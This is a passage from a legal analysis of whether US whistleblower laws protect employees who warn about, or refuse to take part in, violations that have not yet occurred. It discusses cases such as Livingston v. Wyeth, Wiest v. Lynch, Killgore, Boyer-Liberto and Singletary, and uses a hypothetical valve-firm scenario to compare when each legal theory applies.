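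Michael's argument was stronger about the FDA than about the shareholders, because Livingston had much better evidence that the plant was in trouble than that Wyeth would deceive its investors about it. Michael noted that Wyeth faced fines of $15,000 a day, up to $5 million, and had already paid $30 million to settle the earlier case, so investors might well have cared. He also relied on statements in the 2001 and 2002 annual reports that Wyeth was complying with the decree. But the 2001 report came out before the September deadline, and the 2002 report was not due until the following spring, months after Livingston wrote his memos.

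### "Likely to happen"

Three years later, the Administrative Review Board read the law more generously in *Sylvester*, the case of the nurse and the manager who reported false times on patients' charts. It held that section 806 covers a complaint about a violation "about to be committed" if the employee "reasonably believes that the violation is likely to happen". The employee must base that belief on facts she knows.

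The Board did not put a percentage on "likely". In ordinary speech the word suggests better than even odds. The employee has to show that she reasonably believed the odds were that high, but not that they actually were. Two sensible accountants might read the same draft report and put the chance of fraud at 40% and 60%. If both warn about it, the rule on a literal reading protects only the second, because the first does not believe that fraud is likely.

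It is also unclear how soon the violation must be. "About to be committed" suggests days or weeks, while "likely to happen" sets no time limit.

The Administrative Review Board offered weak support for this rule. Most of the decisions it cited protect employees who made reasonable mistakes, which is a separate issue from when the violation occurs. The exception was a 1993 environmental case that referred to an employer "about to violate" the law. In its passage on future violations, the Board did not answer the Fourth Circuit's argument about the present tense. The case was also not a hard test of the rule, because the false times were already on the charts when the two women complained.

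Another part of *Sylvester* may do just as much to protect early warnings. The Board held that employees need not allege each element of fraud, such as an intention to deceive, reliance by investors or financial loss. An unpublished statement has not yet misled anyone or cost anyone money, so an employee who had to point to a deceived investor could almost never warn in time, even though some fraud offences are complete before any loss.

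### Parties at Tyco

A federal appeals court considered the Board's rule in the case of Jeffrey Wiest, who had worked in accounting at Tyco Electronics for about 31 years and had objected to corporate parties. The company's former parent, Tyco International, had been through a notorious scandal under its chief executive, Dennis Kozlowski, which included a much-criticised party.

According to the complaint in the Third Circuit's *Wiest v. Lynch* (2013), Tyco planned a five-day, $350,000 event at a Bahamas resort in 2008. The request for payment charged the whole cost to advertising, including mermaid greeters, costumed pirates and a tattoo artist. Wiest refused to process the payment. He told his supervisor that advertising seemed to be the wrong category and that some of the cost should count as income for the employees who attended. Managers then found that the event included one business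 meeting, which lasted an hour and a half. They concluded that the original accounting treatment would have produced false accounts and a fraudulent tax deduction, and they changed it. Tyco dismissed Wiest in April 2010.

A trial judge threw out his claim, partly because *Livingston* required an existing violation. Two of the three appeals judges reversed that decision in part, reasoning that making an employee wait for a violation she knows is imminent would defeat the Act's purpose.

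Wiest's warning about the Bahamas event was close to a pure forecast, because Tyco had not yet processed the payment when he objected. The majority thought he could reasonably have foreseen a fraudulent deduction, especially since he knew how Kozlowski had handled similar costs. It also accepted his warning about a $335,000 conference in Virginia. Someone who planned to attend had approved the spending, although company rules required the chief executive to approve it.

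Wiest's other objections failed. He had held up a $218,000 request for a Las Vegas conference because it lacked an agenda and proper approval, but missing paperwork does not suggest fraud, and his own department thought it was a genuine business expense. He also said he had "raised questions" about a holiday party and a baby shower, but did not describe what he had told anyone. The court ruled at the start of the lawsuit, so Wiest had won only the chance to prove his allegations.

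The Third Circuit used looser language than the Board. It said a belief is reasonable if a person with the employee's training would think the conduct "could rise to the level of a violation", and "could" is a much lower standard than "likely". But the judges said they were applying *Sylvester*, so "likely to happen" is the safer guide.

Judge Jordan, dissenting, saw Wiest as a bookkeeper asking sensible questions about expenses. He pointed out that Tyco could have deducted the cost of the Bahamas event as either advertising or pay. Yet he described the law as requiring a reasonable belief that the listed kinds of wrongdoing "have occurred or are threatened", so on timing he seems to have been closer to his two colleagues than to the *Livingston* majority.

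### What the end of *Chevron* changes

The Third Circuit relied on *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, rather than claiming to have worked out the best meaning of "reasonably believes" for itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Court Watcher* (2024), *Chevron* generally required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute that the agency administers, even if they would have read the statute differently.

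In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, but it does not normally bind them.

This doesn't automatically undo *Wiest*. The Supreme Court said that it was not reopening earlier decisions merely because they had relied on *Chevron*. How far that statement protects them is less certain. *Wiest* was a lawsuit between an employee and a company, not a challenge to an agency's action, and an employer could argue that the statement doesn't cover such cases. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026), an article on how the justices have since applied *Loper Bright*, lists the force of such precedents among the unresolved questions. For now, trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware must still follow *Wiest*.

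The change matters more in the Fourth Circuit, which includes Virginia and the Carolinas. Before 2024, an agency could sometimes replace a court's reading of an ambiguous statute with its own, so a lawyer there could have argued that *Sylvester* had displaced *Livingston*. That argument is now very hard to make. The Board can still apply its own rule to complaints it hears, but the losing side can appeal to the federal courts.

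Courts elsewhere will follow *Sylvester* only if they find its reasoning persuasive. The Sixth Circuit adopted the Board's approach in 2015 because it found the reasoning convincing, so it has less to reconsider.

OCWR's *Loper Bright in Action* (2025), a presentation from the office that handles workplace disputes in Congress, describes situations in which an agency's view may still deserve deference, such as when a statute uses a term that leaves the agency some flexibility. "Reasonably" looks like such a term, but in section 806 it describes the employee's belief, not the Labor Department's discretion. Congress also let employees take their claims to a federal judge if the department does not decide within 180 days, which makes it harder to argue that the department alone should define the test.

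A court that considers the question afresh could still reach the same answer. In September 2025, for example, a federal appeals court in Washington reconsidered an energy rule it had upheld under *Chevron* and upheld it again, this time as "the best view of the statute", according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation.

Employers have one good argument that the *Livingston* majority did not use. Section 806 also protects employees who take part in a proceeding "filed or about to be filed", so Congress evidently knew how to refer to future events but did so only for proceedings, not for violations. But the Act protects a belief about conduct, and an employee can believe today that next week's announcement will be a fraud. The Senate report on the Act also criticized a "corporate code of silence" that let wrongdoing continue, and a rule that rewards employees for waiting would prolong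 that silence. The Board's reading still seems better, though a judge who prioritizes grammar could reasonably disagree.

### Warnings that sound like complaints about deadlines

Judges have continued to treat forecasts of fraud as protected since *Loper Bright*, but the employees don't always win. Karl Wirth was a senior vice president at the software company Salesforce, which planned to announce at a conference on 20 September 2022 that its customer data platform worked in "real time". According to the trial court's opinion in *Wirth v. Salesforce, Inc* (2024), the product could collect data instantly, but processing, organising and distributing the data each took hours. Wirth objected for months. On 7 September he told a colleague in marketing that the product would not be ready for another nine months, and Salesforce dismissed him two days later.

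Eleven weeks after *Loper Bright*, Judge Angel Kelley let Wirth's claim proceed even though the announcement had not yet happened when he complained. Wirth had adequately shown that he believed the planned false statements could result in securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Salesforce Vice President Advances Retaliation Lawsuit* (2024).

A different judge, Brian Murphy, ended the case in April 2026. He agreed that a jury could find Wirth's belief reasonable (Berkman, 2026, *Federal judge tosses SOX whistleblower retaliation claim*). But the claim also required that the company knew or suspected Wirth was reporting fraud, and Murphy thought Wirth's messages sounded like ordinary objections to a schedule.

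This problem is especially serious for early warnings. Saying "we won't be ready" before an announcement could be an accusation or just project management, while saying "that wasn't true" after a false one is plainly an accusation. One employee-side lawyer whom Berkman quotes thought a jury should have decided what Salesforce suspected, given that Wirth was telling colleagues the company was about to promise something it could not deliver. That seems right on the facts reported. Another lawyer advised employees to put their concerns in writing and explain how shareholders might suffer.

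Livingston, by contrast, named a federal crime in his complaint, so Wyeth almost certainly understood his concern, but the judges thought his fear was unreasonable.

Murphy's ruling does not require an employee to use the word "fraud". Also in April 2026, a federal judge in California allowed a trial on whether an energy company's employee had reasonably believed that its conduct was fraudulent. The employee admitted that he had avoided words like "fraudulent" because he "wanted to keep [his] job", according to the National Law Review. But that ruling was about whether his belief was reasonable, while Wirth lost on the question of what his employer understood.

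Other judges still expect the employee's account to resemble a legal claim for fraud. In March 2026, a California judge dismissed a case by Attaullah Baig, a former WhatsApp security official, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). The judge said Baig had not supplied facts about the elements of securities or wire fraud, but allowed him to try again. Applied strictly, this requirement can defeat a warning even when the judge doesn't object that the violation has not yet happened.

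The Administrative Review Board took a different approach in *Gloss v. Tata Chemicals North America*, decided in June 2026. A finance executive had insisted on recording likely environmental fines in the accounts. His chief executive had first expected penalties of more than $1 million, then removed projected increases for them for two quarters. The Board held that the finance executive's work on recording the fines was protected, even though preventing misstatements was part of his job. It also sent back for a hearing his claim that he had averted a possible bank fraud by clarifying a loan agreement. For that claim, he needed a reasonable belief, not proof of each element of the crime.

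### Which facts make a forecast reasonable?

A deadline is weak evidence by itself. Livingston had good reason to think that his plant would be late, but a late company can ask for more time or admit the delay. Wirth's date was more useful to him because it was the date of a public statement. Salesforce intended to describe the product as real-time on 20 September, but Wirth estimated that this would not be true until the following year, so the company would say something false unless somebody changed the script.

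Drafts and pending transactions can be even stronger evidence, because they show what the company is going to say or record. The request to charge the Bahamas party to advertising was in effect a proposed false entry. An incomplete draft is much less persuasive, as Wiest found with the Las Vegas conference, because the missing details may turn out to be innocent.

Livingston lost even though he said he had been ordered, at least by implication, to conceal something, which ought to be the best evidence that fraud is likely. The majority relied on his admission that he had not accused Kaylos of trying to mislead the FDA when they met. They also cited a report by Wyeth's investigator that Livingston had said he did not believe anyone at the plant would lie intentionally. Livingston denied under oath saying this, and Michael thought a jury should decide whom to believe. The executive in *Gloss*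 had a stronger case because the company did not dispute that he had been working to record the liabilities properly.

Past conduct helps if it resembles the violation the employee predicts. Kozlowski's parties made it easier to believe that Tyco might disguise another one, even though he had run its former parent company rather than Tyco itself. Wyeth's record, as Livingston knew it in July, was mostly one of missed deadlines and unwilling managers, which made further delay likely but was weaker evidence of lying. Wyeth's investigator later found that supervisors were recording untrained workers as trained. That finding supports Livingston's suspicions, but he wrote his memos before it was made, so it could not have been one of his reasons for writing them.

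However strong the evidence is, it must indicate a violation of one of the listed laws. The engineer at the valve firm has very good reason to expect a violation, because her manager ordered her on Wednesday to falsify Friday's safety report. But a false report to a safety regulator is not in itself a listed offence. Even if her firm is publicly traded, she would also need some reason to expect a fraud on its customers or shareholders, such as a draft sales brochure that quotes the false results.

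## When does unfinished conduct already count as a violation?

*Pace* and *Livingston* both protect only reports of violations that have happened or are happening. Neither decision settles when a violation starts, which is often well before the harm that worries the employee. Two managers who agree to deceive a regulator may commit a crime before either writes anything false. An employee who reports their agreement is reporting something that has already happened, even if she thinks of it as a warning.

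Even in Michigan, an employee who spoke up early can therefore succeed without persuading a judge that the whistleblower law covers planned violations, if she shows that there was already a violation to report or that she could reasonably think so. Whether she can show this depends mostly on the law her employer was breaking.

### Attempt, conspiracy and fraudulent schemes

Preparatory offences, such as attempt, are the clearest example of unfinished conduct that already counts as a violation. In most US courts, someone commits an attempt by intending a crime and taking a "substantial step" towards it, which means more than getting ready. Buying a crowbar for a burglary is probably not enough, but levering open a window is. In some states, the test is instead how close the person came to finishing the crime, which usually means they must have gone further.

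At the valve firm, the manager had done everything he could by the time the regulator's website rejected his file on Thursday, so this would be an attempt under either test. But an attempt is a crime only if the law punishes attempts at that particular offence, as state law generally does. Federal law has no general attempt statute, so if the regulator is federal, a lawyer would have to find a statute that covers attempts to file this kind of report. It may be easier to show a violation based on the altered test results. A provision of Sarbanes-Oxley makes it a crime to falsify a record to influence a federal agency's work, and that crime is complete as soon as someone changes the record.

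A conspiracy can begin earlier than an attempt. It is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime, and the general federal statute also requires one of them to do something towards carrying it out. That act can be innocent, such as booking a meeting room. The engineer refused Wednesday's order, so she and the manager had no agreement. Many states have a separate crime of solicitation, which covers asking someone else to commit a crime. By Thursday a colleague had gone along with the plan and altered the results, which probably makes him and the manager conspirators.

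The federal fraud statutes also cover unfinished schemes. A person commits mail or wire fraud by devising, or intending to devise, a scheme to get money or property by deception and using the mail or an interstate electronic message to carry it out. The crime is complete when the letter or message is sent. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court confirmed that prosecutors need not prove that a victim relied on the lie or lost anything. The bank and securities fraud statutes extend to anyone who "attempts to execute" a scheme.

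Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley lists these same four kinds of fraud, so an employee may be able to satisfy *Livingston* without challenging it. If she tells her supervisor in March that the company will deceive investors in May, she has described a future event, but if she adds that the finance director has already emailed the false figures to the bank selling the shares, she may have described a wire fraud that took place in March.

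This would not have made Mark Livingston's own claim succeed. A scheme requires intent to deceive, and he had little evidence of that. The scheme must also be aimed at obtaining money or property, so a lie told only to keep inspectors away may not qualify.

### What the employee has to know

Preparatory offences depend heavily on what people intend, and an employee usually sees only part of what is going on. Under *Sylvester*, she needs facts that point to the crime but does not have to prove each element of it.

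In *Lang v. Northwestern University*, Judge Easterbrook (2006) held that the law did not protect an employee's report because her belief in it, however sincere, had no "reasonable objective basis". Sharon Lang, who worked with tissue samples at a medical foundation in Chicago, had told the FBI that the foundation's executives were lying to the Federal Reserve to get a good bond rating and a cheap loan. The Federal Reserve does not rate bonds or lend to private foundations. Lang had heard the claim as office gossip, which seems to have grown out of news stories about the foundation's debts. Easterbrook contrasted her with an employee in an earlier case who knew of overbilling at first hand, obtained the records and checked with officials that the employer had used them to get paid.

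Easterbrook added that Illinois law protects reports of crime only if the employee has probable cause, the standard police must meet to arrest someone. Lang was alleging a fraud in progress, but the requirement is harder to meet at an earlier stage, when the employee may have evidence only of a conversation and not of a false document or missing money. Evidence that somebody has acted on the conversation, such as a message accepting the plan, an altered file or the error notice from a rejected upload, is much stronger.

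The employee also has to report that evidence. In *Pace*, the Michigan justices remarked that even an attempt to buy the stove would have been a crime, but Pace had reported only what Long said to her.

The employee may also not realise that anyone has broken the law yet. Suppose the engineer knows about the failed upload and writes to the firm's lawyer on Thursday night: "He tried to send it today and he'll try again tomorrow. We can't let him break the law." She thinks the violation is still to come, so a strict judge could say that she did not believe she was reporting an existing one. The better answer is that she reported the facts that made up the attempt and knew they were wrongful, and few employees could be expected to know the legal name for them. The Merit Systems Protection Board took a similar view in *Mason* when it excused federal employees from naming the law if the circumstances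 make it obvious. Still, describing Thursday's attempt would be safer for her than predicting another on Friday.

### A report still in draft

An employer may also break the law while it is still preparing something. Aaron Killgore worked for SpecPro, a firm that helps government agencies with environmental reports. In 2017 the US Army Reserve wanted to use twelve sites near Conroe, Texas, to train helicopter crews in assault landings. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects in advance. SpecPro was drafting an environmental assessment for this plan, a short public document that helps an agency decide whether it needs a fuller study.

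Killgore, the plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit case *Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services, LLC* (2022), learned that military helicopters had been training at the site for more than a decade and that hardly anyone had recorded the effects. According to the evidence, the Army's project leader, Laura Caballero, told the team to leave this history out of the assessment and not to email about it. She also wanted the assessment in three months, although such work often takes nine to eighteen.

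Killgore told Caballero and his own supervisor that the omission would break federal law. When two members of the team slipped indirect references to the earlier flights into a draft, Caballero told them to take those out. SpecPro fired Killgore on 22 June. It finished the assessment in September, and the chapters describing the project did not mention the earlier flights.

SpecPro argued that nobody can violate the National Environmental Policy Act until the environmental assessment is signed, and that Killgore therefore had no violation to disclose in June. Judge Markey's dissent in *Wilk* used the same reasoning, that there could be no violation before payday.

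The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument for two reasons. First, Judge Sanchez thought SpecPro's reading contradicted the wording of California's Labor Code. The Code forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for disclosing information that he has reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation, or because they believe that he "may disclose" such information. Second, Judge Sanchez reasoned that SpecPro's rule would let an employer fire a likely whistleblower, then complete the illegal act and escape liability.

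The argument from the wording is weak because "may disclose" refers to a report the employee has not yet made and leaves open when the violation must happen. Michigan's Act has similar words ("about to report"), and they did not help Pace. The argument about escaping liability is stronger, but it would apply to almost any planned violation, whether or not work on it had begun.

A better reason, given elsewhere in the opinion, is that NEPA is a procedural statute, which regulates how an agency studies a project rather than what it decides. Agencies must take a "hard look" at a project's effects, including how they would add to those of earlier activities. Sanchez asked whether Killgore could reasonably believe that the team was violating NEPA while preparing the assessment. The team could not visit the site or request reports on its history, so there was a good case that the assessment was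 already falling short of a hard look in May and June. SpecPro could reply that a draft can always be corrected, but Caballero had ruled out the obvious ways of correcting this one.

Whether unfinished conduct counts as a violation depends on whether the law governs the work itself or only the finished product. If the valve firm's regulator forbids only filing a false report, a false draft on Thursday breaks no rule. If the regulator also requires firms to keep accurate test records, the firm broke that rule when the colleague changed the results, and the engineer can report that violation without mentioning Friday's filing.

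Killgore won only the chance to put his case to a jury. The trial judge had found his belief unreasonable because an environmental assessment is forward-looking, but the appeals court pointed to regulations that require agencies to consider past actions too. It agreed with the trial judge that worrying about a deadline is not protected activity by itself. Killgore's complaints about the three-month deadline counted only because they were part of a wider complaint that the team was having to write an unlawful report. He lost a separate claim for refusing to take part because he had kept working. California courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of their state's statute, though they may well find this one persuasive.

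### A workplace becoming hostile

Some violations consist of many incidents, so it is hard to say when they begin. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination at work and protects employees who oppose it. A hostile work environment is one form of discrimination, but the harassment must be "severe or pervasive" enough to change the victim's conditions of employment, so a single insult rarely qualifies.

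Robert Jordan, a Black network technician, worked at an IBM office in Maryland. In October 2002, he and a co-worker were watching a news report on the capture of two Black men suspected of a series of sniper murders. The co-worker shouted a racist remark comparing the suspects to monkeys and apes. Jordan reported the remark to managers, and about a month later he lost his job.

In the Fourth Circuit's *Jordan v. Alternative Resources Corp* (2006), a discrimination case that both sides in *Livingston* later relied on, Jordan argued that by objecting to an outburst at a television he had opposed an "incipient violation", since remarks like it would eventually have made the office hostile if nobody had stopped them. Two of the three judges disagreed. They held that one outburst was not a hostile environment, and that Jordan had alleged nothing to suggest that anyone planned to create one or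 that one was likely.

The majority distinguished a case from the previous year, *EEOC v. Navy Federal Credit Union*. Managers there had secretly begun building a false personnel record so that they could fire a Black employee who had complained of discrimination. Her supervisor refused to help, and the credit union fired the supervisor. The law protected the supervisor's refusal even though the managers had not yet fired the employee, because they had already begun to carry out a plan that would plainly have broken the law if completed.

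Jordan also said that the law put employees in a double bind. Employers can sometimes avoid liability for harassment if the victim unreasonably failed to use their complaints procedure. An employee may therefore lose her job by reporting the first incident, or lose her harassment claim by waiting. Judge Niemeyer, writing for the majority, called this a false dilemma. He reasoned that employees do not have to complain until something has happened that a reasonable person would consider unlawful, and that they then have a reasonable time to do so. This is hard to apply in practice, because employees must recognise when several incidents add up to a violation, and judges often disagree about that themselves.

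Judge King dissented, and the full court split 5–5 on whether to rehear the case, which left the decision in place. King accepted that a violation had to be in progress. He thought that a remark like this one could be the beginning of a hostile environment, so an employee who objected to it was objecting to part of the violation. The Fourth Circuit majority described him, not quite fairly, as wanting to extend Title VII to "potential violations".

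His view largely prevailed nine years later. Reya Boyer-Liberto was a waitress at a hotel in Ocean City, Maryland. In September 2010 a restaurant manager screamed at her, threatened her job and called her a racial slur, then used the slur again the next day. Boyer-Liberto complained to the hotel's human resources director on 17 September, and on 21 September the hotel told her she was fired.

In 2015 the full Fourth Circuit sent Boyer-Liberto's case back to the lower court. Its decision, *Boyer-Liberto v. Fontainebleau Corporation*, kept the rule that a violation "may be complete, or it may be in progress", but overruled *Jordan*'s demand for evidence of a plan or a likely hostile environment. Harassers seldom announce their plans, and a workplace can become hostile without anyone planning it. The majority also thought the old test discouraged the early complaints that Title VII depends on.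 Under the new test, a complaint about a single incident is protected if the incident was "physically threatening or humiliating", because an employee can then reasonably believe that a hostile environment is under way. A jury could find that the hotel unlawfully punished Boyer-Liberto for complaining even if it decided that the workplace was never hostile.

Niemeyer, now in dissent, accepted that Boyer-Liberto had acted responsibly in reporting the slur but would have held that she reported it too soon to be protected. The majority understandably found this baffling. He also predicted a flood of lawsuits over offensive remarks. The majority replied that its test matters only when an employer has punished someone for complaining, which employers can avoid doing.

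The new test depends on severity instead of probability. A vicious insult may be no more likely to recur than a mild one, but it takes fewer vicious insults to make a workplace hostile, so the first vicious insult is closer to a violation than the first mild one. The rule in *Sylvester* still depends on probability.

The full court's ruling probably does little for someone like Livingston. It made harassment in progress easier to show but did not extend protection to violations that have yet to begin. Much of the reasoning was also specific to harassment, where the law practically requires victims to complain. A corporate whistleblower in the Fourth Circuit can still cite *Navy Federal* if managers have started to carry out an unlawful plan.

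### "Efforts to stop" a false claim

The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Congress passed it during the Civil War because contractors were defrauding the government. Private individuals can sue under it on the government's behalf and keep a share of what they recover.

The False Claims Act's retaliation clause, section 3730(h), once covered only steps "in furtherance of" a lawsuit under the Act. Courts therefore asked whether a lawsuit was at least a "distinct possibility" when the employee acted. Congress extended the clause to efforts to stop violations in 2009 and adjusted it again in 2010, so it now protects lawful acts in furtherance of a lawsuit "or other efforts to stop 1 or more violations". The verb "stop" suits early warnings much better than "report" does, because it can mean preventing a violation as well as ending one.

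David Grant maintained engines for United Airlines at an Air Force base in South Carolina. He alleged that the company certified repairs it had not done and signed off on crack inspections during months when the base lacked the required instrument. In March 2014 he wrote to a senior manager that these practices could cause an engine to fail catastrophically. The next day, United told him he would lose his job.

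In *United States ex rel. Grant v. United Airlines Inc* (2018), the Fourth Circuit held that the newer wording of the False Claims Act protects an employee who acts on an objectively reasonable belief that the employer "is violating, or soon will violate" the Act. The employee's actions must also aim to stop a violation of that Act, so a complaint about poor maintenance alone would not qualify. Grant had accused the company of cheating the Air Force, which was paying for the repairs.

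The same court had decided *Livingston* ten years earlier. The statutes' different wording mostly explains why it protected warnings of future fraud in the later case but not in *Livingston*. Still, it is odd that an employee gets more protection for warning about a false invoice than about a false annual report.

Grant complained mainly about what United had already done, but the words "soon will violate" still mattered because, as far as his court complaint showed, the false claim might not have happened yet. His separate claim that United had defrauded the government failed. United was a subcontractor, three steps removed from the Air Force, and two of the three judges thought Grant had not explained whether anyone had ever billed the government for the bad repairs, or whether someone had fixed them first. All three judges let his retaliation claim continue.

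Sylvia Singletary's case involved a clearer gap between the warning and the violation. She was the veterinarian responsible for laboratory animals at Howard University, which received research money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). From summer 2013 to spring 2014, she repeatedly told her superiors that the animals' rooms were too hot and that this broke the conditions of the university's grants. In April 2014 she found 21 mice dead from heat exhaustion and emailed the NIH. A vice president berated her for humiliating the university, which then cut her appointment short.

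When Singletary complained in the autumn that Howard University's animals were being overheated, any false claim was still weeks or months away. The university would make one only when it certified that it was meeting the welfare standards, as it had to do every year, and the certificates were due on 1 December and 31 January. In *Singletary v. Howard University* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that she had adequately alleged a reasonable belief that the university "was or would soon be" making false certifications. Judge Millett called this part of the False Claims Act "preventative".

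Millett also stated the test without "soon", as a belief that the employer "is violating, or will violate" the Act. She probably did not mean to remove the time limit, because she cited *Grant* for this version and quoted *Grant*'s wording directly afterwards. Read literally, her version would protect a warning about a certificate due in two years.

Judge Katsas dissented because he doubted that the university knew what Singletary was trying to stop. He considered her complaints about hot rooms and breaches of the grant conditions part of a veterinarian's job, and she had never mentioned fraud. Katsas was right that the majority read her legal complaint generously, since it did not say that she had urged anyone not to sign a false certificate. However, she had told her superiors to report the problem to the NIH, and anyone told that should be able to work out that certifying compliance would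 be false. The same difficulty later defeated Karl Wirth's claim against Salesforce.

In *United States ex rel. Kini v. Tata Consultancy Services, Ltd* (2025), the D.C. Circuit repeated the test without extending it. Anil Kini told his employer that it was using cheaper visas for foreign workers who needed a more expensive kind. He alleged that this was already happening, so the court did not have to consider a future violation.

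*Kini* is more useful on mistakes of law. The judges held that the company did not owe the government fees for visas it had never applied for, so there was no false claim of the kind Kini alleged, but they still let him sue for retaliation. Katsas again dissented on that point, because Kini had complained about visa fraud, not about money owed to the government.

### How early each argument works

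The table compares these arguments using the valve firm, assuming that it also sells to the US Navy and will send Friday's false report with its invoice. Harassment does not fit that example, so its column describes a campaign against a colleague at the same stages.

| Stage | Preparatory offence or scheme | Unlawful preparation of work | Hostile workplace | Effort to stop a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
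| 1. Idea discussed (Monday) | No | No | No | No |
| 2. Intention stated (Tuesday) | Rarely, because one person cannot conspire alone | No | No | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes the manager will do it |
| 3. Instruction given (Wednesday) | Possibly solicitation; conspiracy once someone agrees and acts | Yes, if the law governs the work and the instruction is already distorting it | Only if managers have started to carry out the plan | Yes |
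| 4. Preparation or attempt (Thursday) | Usually | Yes, if the law governs the work | Yes, if a plan such as the one in *Navy Federal* is in motion | Yes |
| 5. Conduct under way (Friday morning) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the first threatening or humiliating incident | Yes |
| 6. Conduct completed (Friday noon) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to correct the claim or prevent another |

Killgore's case belongs at the third and fourth stages because Caballero had given the instruction and the team was writing the draft. *Boyer-Liberto* belongs at the fifth because the judges treated a serious incident as a sign that the violation had begun, even if the employee had seen only one.

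On Tuesday, when the manager has announced his plan but nobody has acted on it, only the False Claims Act clearly helps the engineer. She would have to connect his announcement to the Navy's money, preferably in writing. If the firm had no government customers, she would usually have to wait until someone acted on the plan, or rely on a whistleblower law that covers planned violations.

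## Is an employee protected for refusing to take part in a coming violation?

On Wednesday, the manager at the valve firm orders the engineer to change the failed tests to passes, and she refuses. State law may forbid the firm from firing her for refusing, even if it does not protect her for warning about Friday's report.

Laws that protect refusals have to cover future violations, because people can only refuse to do things they have not yet done. If the engineer is the only person who could alter the results, her refusal may prevent the violation, and a rule that required a completed violation would then not protect her.

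California's Labor Code, as quoted by the Ninth Circuit in *Killgore*, the environmental consultant's case, protects "refusing to participate in an activity that would result in a violation" of a statute, rule or regulation. Section 20 of Illinois's Whistleblower Act, *Retaliation for certain refusals prohibited*, protects an employee who refuses to participate in an activity because of a "good faith belief that such participation would result in a violation". The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects government employees who refuse an order that "would require the individual to violate" a law, rule or regulation.

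Because of the word "would," the test is whether the employee's obedience would lead to a violation, regardless of how likely or near that violation is. The engineer has to show that doing what the manager asked would break the law, which is true even if he would have changed his mind on Thursday. She does not have to meet the *Sylvester* requirement of showing that the firm was likely to file a false report.

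The federal wording is narrower than California's in one respect, because the order must require the employee herself to break the law. Suppose the only relevant law forbids filing a false report, and the manager plans to file it himself. If the engineer changed the results, she would be taking part in an activity that leads to a violation, which is enough in California. A federal agency that employed her could argue that she would not have broken the law herself.

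### An order to rehire a subcontractor

Before 1989, federal employees had no right to refuse an order they thought was unlawful. They had to follow the order and challenge it afterwards, a principle known as "comply, then grieve". When Congress was considering the Whistleblower Protection Act, associations of government managers asked it to keep that principle, and one wanted an exception only for life-threatening situations. Congress gave employees a limited right to refuse.

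Timothy Rainey, a State Department official, helped oversee contracts for a training programme in Africa. By his account, his supervisor ordered him to tell a contractor to rehire a subcontractor it had dropped. Rainey refused because he thought this would break the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main set of purchasing rules, by interfering in the contractor's personnel decisions. In October 2013 the supervisor took away his contract duties.

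At the time, the Act protected only a refusal to violate "a law". Its rule on disclosures does not protect those "specifically prohibited by law". While Rainey's hearing was under way, the Supreme Court held in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) that "law" in the disclosure rule meant only a statute, partly because the same passage used the longer phrase "law, rule, or regulation".

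In *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016), Judge Bryson of the Federal Circuit applied the same reasoning to refusals. The Act uses "law, rule, or regulation" eight lines above "a law", so he concluded that Congress meant the two phrases to differ. Rainey had refused to break a regulation, not a statute, so he lost without any ruling on whether the order was improper.

Bryson's narrow reading of "law" in *Rainey* is hard to fault as a reading of the text, but it took protection away from employees. The same narrow meaning had helped whistleblowers in *MacLean*, because it stopped agencies from banning disclosures simply by writing a regulation. Bryson accepted that the policy arguments for covering regulations had some force and said that Congress could change the Act.

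The U.S. *Follow the Rules Act* (2017) inserted "rule, or regulation" after "law", so that federal employees are also protected when they refuse an order that would require them to violate a rule or regulation. In an earlier debate on the proposal, a supporter warned that without the change, employees might need to do extensive legal research before deciding whether to apply their own agency's standards (Congressional Record, 2016).

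### A deckhand and the bilges

In Texas, the protection for refusals comes from court decisions. Michael Hauck, a deckhand, said his employer told him to pump the dirty water from the boat's bilges into the surrounding water. A placard on board stated that this was illegal. Hauck refused after he telephoned the Coast Guard, which confirmed it. The company fired him and said it did so because he had refused to swab the deck and keep a radio watch, among other failings.

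Justice Wallace (1985), in *Sabine Pilot Service, Inc. v. Hauck*, created a "very narrow exception" to at-will employment that allowed Hauck to take his claim to trial. It covers an employee fired solely for refusing to perform an illegal act that carries criminal penalties.

"Solely" is much harder to meet than the "contributing factor" standard in Sarbanes-Oxley cases. The Fifth Circuit explained its effect in a case brought by a concierge supervisor who said the Ritz-Carlton had fired her for refusing to procure prostitutes for a hotel visitor. Under the Texas rule, an employer is not liable if it fires someone both for refusing to commit an illegal act and for a legitimate reason. So Hauck would lose if his employer had fired him partly for neglecting the radio watch, even if the pumping was illegal.

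### Does the order have to be illegal?

Since so many whistleblower laws excuse reasonable mistakes, one might expect refusal laws to do the same. California's does not.

Patrick Nejadian supervised approvals of septic systems for Los Angeles County. After a wildfire destroyed several homes, he said his director told him to disregard parts of the plumbing code so that owners could rebuild with their existing systems. Nejadian refused. A jury found that the county had retaliated against him and awarded him almost $300,000 on two claims.

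In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), the California Court of Appeal overturned the verdict. The court said that under state law, an employee who reports a violation needs only a reasonable belief in it, while one who refuses to take part must show that the activity "actually would result" in a violation. A judge, not the jury, decides whether it would. The state's model jury instructions (CACI) now also require that the refused activity would result in a violation.

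Nejadian had mostly referred to "the Code" without naming a provision. The plumbing code allowed the minimum necessary exceptions for buildings destroyed by fire, and he had not shown that the county exceeded them. His lawyer also argued that one approval broke the county's guidelines on rebuilding, but the court held that refusing to breach guidelines is not enough for protection.

The court's analysis suggests that the existence of a violation can depend on facts, although the court described it as a purely legal question that needs no findings of fact. In one dispute, about a new spa, the answer depended partly on whether the spa would affect the septic system. The contractor said in emails that it would not, and Nejadian had no evidence that it would. An employee who refuses an order in California may therefore need evidence about what would have happened if she had obeyed.

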